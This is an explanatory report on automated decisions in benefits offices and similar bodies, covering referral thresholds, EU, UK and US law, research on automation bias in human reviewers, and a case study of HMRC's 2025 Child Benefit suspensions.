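A second arrangement has software approve the easy cases and leaves every refusal to a person. The DWP describes its system for Universal Credit advances roughly this way. This arrangement has people spend their time on the decisions that can harm claimants most, but wrong approvals go unnoticed without random checks.

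Under a referral system, software approves or refuses the cases it can predict with confidence and passes the uncertain ones to a person. Computer scientists call this deferral, and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes it as a popular approach with a large literature. However, a model's uncertainty isn't evidence that a person will know better, because some claims are unpredictable for everyone. The paper instead finds cases that no model one could feasibly build can tell apart, and then tests whether experts can. An office can run a rough version of this test by taking old claims with nearly equal scores and checking whether officials' decisions picked out the ineligible ones.

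An organisation can instead show staff a score for each case and have them decide. This keeps discretion in every case but saves little of their time, and they may follow the score too readily or ignore it. The last option is to use no model and leave decisions to officials, or use a fixed rule or a lottery. This is the right choice where prediction adds little, as may have been true of the individual scores in Wisconsin, or where a prediction is the wrong basis for the decision.

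### Working out which claims to refer

Let p be the chance that a claim is ineligible. Suppose that approving an ineligible claim costs 5, refusing an eligible one costs 20, and a review costs 1. The 20 has to include the harm to the claimant as well as the office's own expenses. For one claim, the expected costs are:

- approve: 5p
- refuse: 20(1 − p)
- refer to a reviewer who is always right: 1

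Without reviewers, the office would refuse a claim when 20(1 − p) < 5p, which means p is above 0.80. With perfect reviewers, referral is better than approval when 1 < 5p, or p is above 0.20, and better than refusal when 1 < 20(1 − p), or p is below 0.95. The office should therefore refer claims with p between 0.20 and 0.95.

Now suppose reviewers get 10% of eligible claims wrong and 10% of ineligible ones. A referral costs 1 for the review, plus a tenth of the cost of each possible mistake:

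1 + 0.1 × 5p + 0.1 × 20(1 − p) = 3 − 1.5p

Referral is better than approval when 3 − 1.5p < 5p, so 6.5p > 3 and p > 0.46. It is better than refusal when 3 − 1.5p < 20 − 20p, so 18.5p < 17 and p < 0.92. The band where referral is best shrinks to values of p between 0.46 and 0.92.

The lower limit rises a long way because reviewers can wrongly refuse eligible claimants. Take 100 claims with p at 0.30. If the office approves them all, the 30 ineligible claims cost it 150. If it reviews them all, the reviews cost 100, the three ineligible claims that reviewers miss cost 15, and the seven eligible claims they wrongly refuse cost 140. The total is 255. If each wrong refusal costs 50 instead of 20, the lower limit rises to 0.63, and the office should approve more claims without review.

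The referral band disappears when the reviewers' error rate reaches 37.5%. Referral saves the most at p = 0.80, where approval and refusal both cost 4. A referral there costs 1 + 8e, where e is the error rate, and this reaches 4 when e is 0.375. An office short of reviewers should start with claims near 0.80, where a review by someone with a 10% error rate saves 2.2. The same review saves only 0.35 at 0.90, so working down from the highest score would waste much of the reviewers' time.

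### The five arrangements on the same claims

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive. For 800 of them p is 0.05, for 150 it is 0.60 and for 50 it is 0.96. The table uses the same costs and 10% error rate, and assumes for illustration that seeing a score halves an official's errors.

| Arrangement | Claims reviewed | Ineligible claims approved | Eligible claims refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, refusing above 0.80 | 0 | 130 | 2 | 690 |
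| Automatic approval below 0.46, a person for the rest | 200 | 54 | 6 | 593 |
| Referral between 0.46 and 0.92 | 150 | 49 | 8 | 555 |
| A person decides every claim with a score | 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 1,867 |
| No model | 1,000 | 18 | 82 | 2,733 |

The last two rows assume that officials get one in ten easy claims wrong, which is probably too high. If they erred on only 1% of the 800 easy claims, the total without a model would be about 1,350, most of it staff time.

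Referral has the lowest total cost, but for every 1,000 claims it refuses 48 ineligible and two eligible claimants without human review. Having a person review those 50 claims adds 38 to the total. The reviews cost 50 and the ineligible claims that reviewers wrongly approve cost 24, while fewer wrong refusals save 36. The increase is small, and it means a person considers every claim before it is refused, which the law in many places requires anyway. Automatic approval with human refusal is probably the better choice for most benefits offices.

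### What breaks when p is wrong

The rule assumes that p is a real probability, which a raw score may not be. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 did not necessarily mean that 56% of applications with that score deserved investigation. An office has to check scores against past outcomes before using them as p.

Suppose the office refers claims that score between 0.46 and 0.92 to a person and decides the rest automatically. If 100 claims score 0.97 but their true rate is 0.80, the office refuses them all and makes 20 wrong refusals instead of the expected three. These cost 400 instead of 60, while reviewing the claims would have cost 180. If 100 claims score 0.10 but their true rate is 0.60, the office approves them all at a cost of 300 instead of the expected 50, while review would have cost 210.

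An overconfident model pushes scores towards 0 and 1, out of the referral band. Nobody then reviews the cases in which it is most wrong, and the low number of referrals looks like a success.

A score can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for a small group. Suppose 1,000 claims are each given a 0.97 probability of being ineligible, and 30 turn out to be eligible, as the score predicts. If 50 of the claims come from people who care for a relative, and 10 of those 50 are eligible, refusing all 1,000 automatically would wrongly refuse 20% of the carers' claims, compared with 3% overall. The office should check calibration near each limit and for each group, and have staff review a random share of the claims that it would otherwise decide automatically. Where it has too few outcomes to check calibration for a group, it should refer that group's claims to staff.

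### European Union law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

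In the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies whether or not anyone objects. The judgment also means an organisation can't avoid the article by adding a clerk who nearly always follows a score. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) see a clear policy preference in the GDPR for keeping people involved in decisions. They add that the GDPR sets a high standard for consent, comparable to consent to medical treatment. Someone who needs money for food can hardly refuse to consent, so a benefits office will normally need a law that authorises its system. Article 22 makes no exception for favourable decisions, so the office needs that authority for automatic approvals too.

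The EU may change the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the proposal similarly.

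Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem less keen. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council text appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists GDPR amendments on pseudonymised data, research and breach notices, among others, but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article therefore still applied in late October 2026, and Parliament could yet revive the Commission's version.

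Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a fully automated system could comply with it and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

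The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but the compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and The National Law Review reported in July that the changes had entered into force. An organisation that buys a system now will probably still be using it in December 2027, so it should ask for the Article 14 features in the contract.

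### British law

Britain has moved in the opposite direction to the Court of Justice. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general prohibition with a duty to provide safeguards, an organisation may automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which decisions about disability benefits would almost certainly need.

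For an ordinary decision, data protection law therefore requires only that a person review the outcome on request, after the software has decided. That may be enough when a store card is refused, but a claimant whose benefit is stopped is left without money until somebody answers, so a public body should set itself a higher standard. The House of Lords' rule on discretion also still applies, whatever data protection law permits.

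Whether an organisation owes these safeguards depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO tries to define meaningful involvement in its draft guidance of March 2026. According to the draft assessment, only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that true automation is uncommon because people remain involved. But many of the employers it spoke to about recruitment relied on automated tools without effective oversight, which suggests that some organisations misclassify automated decisions as decision support. If a tool rejects CVs that no recruiter opens, the employer owes each applicant the safeguards.

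### American state law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but states have passed laws about particular decisions. Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, a medical director must individually review a claim or a request for treatment before a health insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Insurers can still approve requests automatically. The law in effect requires the second of the five arrangements, for a decision where a mistake can be severe and a patient's doctor often knows something that isn't in the file.

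In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. The state's latest measure on dismissals dates from September 2026. An employer with staff in California should check its terms and start date, and have a manager make every dismissal decision in the meantime. Losing a job is a serious harm, the data often omit the reasons for a bad month's figures, and dismissals are rare enough for a manager to hear each person out.

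## Making human review a real check

A law or office policy that requires a person to decide doesn't ensure that she will notice when the software is wrong. If a model wrongly flags 50 claims and the official who reviews them agrees every time, the office has paid for 50 reviews that protected none of the claimants. An organisation that relies on reviewers therefore has to find out whether they catch mistakes, and arrange the work so that they can.

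### Two kinds of error

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that automation bias causes. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an official stops a payment because a model flagged an eligible claim. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omissions are harder to discover, because officials rarely reopen a file that the system has passed. People can also make the opposite mistake of disregarding a good system, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

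Researchers have mostly linked automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong advice, to jobs that involve several tasks at once. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that it also appears when people have only one task, and that it may be partly due to the difficulty of verifying the output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

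Some officials may suspect a mistake but let it stand. The EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data.

Bad advice from a person can do about as much damage as bad advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount with either label.

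### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. A purported AI suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

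| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 wrong. The drop is too large to dismiss, though the experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly with no suggestion. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

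A smaller study tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to Sánchez. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a normal clinic.

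Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without those errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

AI support can still improve results overall. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. Readers working alone might find 73 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10. With the AI's help, they might find 86 of the 90 but only 4 of the other 10. The total rises from 80 to 90, even though automation bias makes readers miss three more of the cancers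 the AI didn't flag. A hospital should want the ten extra diagnoses and still look for a way to prevent the three additional misses.

### Recruiters, lenders and biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied what happens when AI advice is biased against a group. They recruited 575 people online and gave them four minutes to pick three of five job candidates for interview. Four of the five had equally good résumés, two from White candidates and two from candidates of one other race. The fifth was unqualified and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. After excluding unusable data, the researchers analysed 1,526 selections by 528 participants across 16 occupations.

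Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose White and other candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. When the simulated AI copied the milder bias the researchers had measured in real language models, it recommended White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who rated the AI's advice as poor changed their choices considerably in some conditions.

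Most participants were probably not recruiters and had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so it was not foolish to use the AI's advice to break a tie. But each choice between qualified candidates looks defensible by itself, so reviewing cases one at a time cannot catch this kind of discrimination. It appears only when someone counts the choices for each group, and an employer needs someone to do this even if it tells its recruiters to watch for bias.

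People who have their own reasons to prefer a candidate follow advice less closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers, as a stand-in for job performance, and decide how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well.

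Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them which kind they had. The professionals followed the two models equally, but not closely. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model.

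This weak influence still changed the results for men and women. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove the bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries stress different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both are true, so the overseers lost much of the models' accuracy and still let some of the discrimination through. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of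 fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

### Staff who did not follow the score

In the American admissions experiment, the two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For these applicants, Lee and colleagues estimate that showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about −0.2 to 1.1.

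That rules out officers simply doing what the score suggested, but the score could still have had a modest influence. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a change of one percentage point would be roughly a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission.

Staff at a child-welfare hotline seem to have been a useful check on a risk-scoring tool. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval.

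Several things may explain why these staff did better than the people in the experiments. They had information that the models lacked, such as the call itself for call workers and letters of recommendation for admissions officers. The university also presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, rather than as advice to admit or refuse, and expected its experienced officers to use their own judgement. The experiments often used planted errors, short time limits or strangers with nothing at stake. But neither field study varied these conditions, so nobody knows which mattered.

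The admissions result also doesn't show that officers caught errors. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or only disregarded small differences in it. The two models were about equally accurate, so neither model's score was known to be wrong, and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer to check them against. An officer who never looked at the score would have produced the same result. The hotline study is better evidence of a working check, because the researchers knew which scores were wrong.

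### Measuring whether a reviewer catches mistakes

We can describe a reviewer by the share of wrong recommendations she corrects and the share of right ones she overturns. Beck and colleagues call leaving a mistake in place "undercorrection" and changing something that was right "overcorrection".

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and four reviewers each handle all of them.

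| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations caught | Right ones overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignores the system, and is right 80% of the time | 260 | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| Overrides 78 cases at random | 78 | 8 | 70 | 162 |
| Checks the file, and overrides 78 cases | 78 | 60 | 18 | 58 |

The second reviewer catches the most mistakes but doubles the number of wrong decisions. The last two reviewers override the system equally often, but one leaves almost three times as many wrong decisions as the other, so a manager who tracks only override rates can't tell them apart.

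An office should calculate the two rates separately for recommendations to pay and recommendations to refuse, because a wrong payment and a wrong refusal do different harm. It also has to know which recommendations were wrong. To find out, it can have a second official decide a random sample of cases again, but she must not see the recommendation or the first official's decision. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same suggestion influenced them all.

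The office can learn more if reviewers record a judgement before they see the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a proposal to measure automation bias by counting the cases where a person changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the system. Cases where the person was wrong from the start are left out, because the system didn't mislead them. Counting the opposite changes too is fairer, because a reviewer who abandons five right answers but corrects twenty wrong ones has gained from the advice.

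### Arranging the work

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance on it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The DWP goes further with its fraud model by hiding the score from the official altogether. But the reviewer then has to do the whole job herself, so the office saves little time.

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the model's answer may also stick to a wrong answer. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some physicians may have stuck to their first impression, though they did not test this. Judging first therefore makes most sense where the reviewer is about as good as the model, or has information the model lacks.

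A reviewer also needs a way to check the fact that led to a flag, such as by phoning the claimant or looking at the original bank statement. Explanations of the score are a poor substitute. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A note that "income in March does not match the employer's return" is more useful to an official than a list of weights for 15 features, because it identifies a document she can check.

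Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI helps in mammography but GPT-4 did not help the physicians. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. No trial has tested the idea, but it fits the evidence better than the view that some professions are more gullible.

Reviewers need the authority to override a system's recommendations without being penalised for it. The EDPS notes that when Ofqual calculated England's exam grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Procedures can also discourage overrides in less obvious ways. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but overriding it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, tired officials will get into the habit of accepting.

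Beck and colleagues tested a version of this problem with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were right, whether anyone who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. People who had to supply corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong figures. The bonus made no consistent difference. When an office can't make overriding effortless, it can make agreeing take about as much work, for example by asking for the document that supports the decision in either case.

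Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else in the experiment. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate, while people who liked automation relied on it too much. This isn't a good reason to hire only sceptics, because the correct figure was in a table on the page, where anyone who doubted the AI could check its answer. In a bail court or a benefits office, the right answer is harder to look up, and a sceptic may overturn many correct recommendations.

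Planting cases with wrong recommendations is a practical way to measure reviewers, and several of the experiments above used the same principle. The office takes old files whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to some, and mixes them all into the queue. Some of the wrong cases should be files the system appears to have passed, or the test will miss errors of omission. The office should tell staff that such cases exist and make sure no decision on them reaches a real claimant.

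A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often one reviewer catches mistakes. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 69%. It is usually better to judge the whole team at first, since a low rate for everyone suggests a fault in the arrangement rather than in the staff. It is less certain whether planted cases also keep people alert, but the research on first impressions suggests using them early. If the first ten recommendations a new official reviews are all correct, she starts out like Dratsch's radiologists, so her first week of training could include three known mistakes.

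These measures work only if reviewers have enough time. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks, which is perhaps enough to confirm that the name on the file matches the name on the screen. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day.

According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, some studies found that people depend more on automation when they are short of time, and others found that they depend on it less. Either way, officials need enough time to read the evidence in a case, such as bank statements.

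An office that can't afford more reviewers may catch more mistakes by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose 40 of the 400 recommendations are wrong. If the reviewer glances at all of them and catches a fifth of the mistakes, she corrects eight. If she instead spends her day on the 48 most doubtful cases, 19 of which are wrong, and catches four-fifths of the mistakes, she corrects 15. If she picked 48 at random, she would correct only about four, so the gain depends on knowing which cases are doubtful. The other 352 decisions are then automated, and the office needs legal authority for that, as it probably did when she only glanced at them.

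### Whether people lose the skill to check

A reviewer who works with a system for years may get worse at doing the job without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools that mark suspicious spots help doctors find more adenomas. In one trial, the share of patients found to have at least one rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

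Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began to use AI routinely. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients in the later period.

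*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published responses that offer other explanations. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and a shorter inspection would find less even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. The critics find that hard to reconcile with a real decline in ability, though a study of this size could miss a moderate fall in a rarer finding.

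The loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established, and nobody knows whether it would last or would affect officials who read claims. An organisation can test for it cheaply by having each reviewer decide a random share of cases with the system switched off, from the first month onwards, and comparing the reviewer's accuracy on those cases over time. These cases also keep reviewers in practice in case the system breaks down.

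### The objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), argues that these policies can do harm even when agencies follow them. People mostly can't provide the oversight the rules require, but the rules still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the recommendation gets the blame, even if a vendor built the system and a manager gave her 400 cases a day.

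Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

Workers in the hotline study did resist wrong scores, so Green's first premise is too strong if it means that people can never do this. Approval in advance also can't protect a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw, so somebody still has to be able to look at her case. A public review can become a formality as easily as an official's signature, particularly if the agency writes the evidence itself.

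The EDPS agrees that adding a human reviewer is unlikely by itself to prevent harm, and that organisations should not use the reviewer to deflect responsibility. It still wants them to keep human oversight and design it properly. The EU Policy Lab also recommends moving from individual overseers to a wider system of oversight, with clear rules on when to override automated decisions and regular monitoring of the results.

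These replies do not refute Green's claim about legitimacy. Lee and colleagues found that the officers in their study were not swayed by the scores, but they cite Green and warn against reading their result as an endorsement of human oversight in general. His demand for evidence is also the part of his proposal that a single organisation can most easily adopt without waiting for a legislature. Before it tells the public that a person checks every decision, it can publish how many planted mistakes its reviewers caught, how many correct recommendations they overturned, and how long they had for each case.

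## Moving from a pilot to full use and correcting errors

A pilot tests software together with the staff who check its results, the letters they send and the number of cases they handle. If an organisation changes any of these when it expands, the pilot's results may no longer apply, even if the software stays the same. This happened when HMRC expanded its Child Benefit checks. The checks relied on a data match, so neither bad training data nor a retrained model could have caused the problems.

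### What HMRC tested in 2024

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and a claimant who moves abroad usually loses it. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so wrong payments can continue for years. For its pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly selected claimants. The Home Office checked them against airline passenger records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

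Passenger records include people who booked a flight and never boarded it, and the Home Office warned HMRC that the records could only be the start of an enquiry. Experienced staff therefore looked each person up in the payroll tax records and dropped anyone who still seemed to have a job in Britain. According to the National Audit Office, this check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, stopped their payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It found 2,245 ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

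Even in the pilot, about two in five of the families whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them. HMRC saw the result as a success because 61% of the enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments.

### What changed before the rollout

In May 2025 a workshop of HMRC staff moved the employment check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. Payroll records can be hard to interpret because, for example, a company director can appear on a British payroll while living abroad.

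The workshop also approved a 73-question form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The pilot's form had 14 questions. HMRC did not test the new form, and believes most of the claimants received it.

The Home Office's match also changed, without anyone at HMRC deciding on it, to cover absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice the change until after the rollout had begun. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that some parents received letters about holidays they had taken up to three years earlier.

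A cross-government board reviewed the pilot's results and supported wider use of the data, which received final approval in July. The approval rested on the results of a process that HMRC had already decided to change, but HMRC did not tell the board about the change. It had no duty to do so, because the board's approval covered only the sharing of data, not what HMRC did afterwards. No single senior official within HMRC was responsible for the scheme.

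### Who lost their payments

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in each. The Detail describes a woman who did not board her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated any decisions, because staff suspended each payment manually and considered the evidence before ending a claim. That review was a safeguard against wrongly ending claims, but if staff suspended payments just because a match had appeared, those suspensions were still automated decisions.

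Travel records were a particular problem for families in Northern Ireland, because many fly out from Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border that produces no passenger record. HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and eventually found 744 of the claimants (90%) eligible.

*HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. That explanation is hard to accept. If those 140 cases resembled the later ones, about 126 of the claimants were eligible, compared with the 64 expected from the pilot's overall rate. A simple breakdown by region would have shown a difference that large.

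### Reading the 54%, the 38% and the 71%

The National Audit Office compared the pilot and the rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Found eligible on other evidence | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
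| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Unsettled in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Both columns include the people whom the employment check cleared, so dropping that check does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%. Doing the same check later changes who loses money in the meantime, but not the share found ineligible.

The fall must have other causes. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and it thinks this explains the difference. Some ineligible people may have kept their benefit that way. The late employment check was also simpler than the pilot's and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. The longer look-back period may have included people who had been away and returned. In both years, HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

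Moving the employment check to later in the process caused more eligible families to lose payments. These families made up 34 of every 100 matches in the pilot and 59 in the rollout, where the late check cleared 22 of those 59. Keeping the check at the start would have spared up to 5,327 families, perhaps somewhat fewer because some might have failed the pilot's stricter version. In total, 14,156 eligible families had their payments suspended. The National Audit Office's headline figure of more than 8,000 seems to leave out those cleared by the employment check.

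Newspapers reported much higher error rates. In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71%, by the end of December. Two months later he lowered his estimate of the share suspended incorrectly to around 60%, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Beyond the Vote's summary of his letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), explains that recording errors had led HMRC to count cases that staff assessed but never opened.

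The corrected figures, which Marks sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026, also show why early results mislead.

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
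| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

Parents who were still in Britain had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC closed their cases first. It then waited for people who never answered, many of whom had presumably left the country. The closed cases therefore overstated the scheme's error rate, which in December appeared to be 92%. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* had reported in November that HMRC had confirmed about 15% of the flagged claimants as eligible, but that figure understated the error rate because most of the cases were still open.

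### A slow start without a stop condition

HMRC started slowly, opening about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks before increasing the pace in mid-September. A slow start helps only if somebody examines the early cases before the numbers rise. HMRC tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved, but had no target for how claimants were treated.

HMRC had some warning from telephone calls. In the third week, it handled calls equal to 10% of its open enquiries. The rate fell to 4% when a large batch of new enquiries opened in mid-September, then rose to 13% two weeks later. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 more enquiries, the highest number of any week. It did not stop until the end of the month.

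HMRC then made improvements fairly quickly. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments and trained the newer staff to do a simplified employment check, which suggests that it could have simplified the check in May instead of removing it. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and set up a dedicated telephone team. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries in which it confirmed the claimant as eligible.

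### What the scheme saved

Based on the pilot, HMRC expected to save £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every £1 it spent. It planned to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year and save £128 million. In the rollout, it found about 9,500 and saved an estimated £60 million. The saving per ineligible claim was close to what HMRC had planned, at a little over £6,000, so the shortfall came from finding fewer claims.

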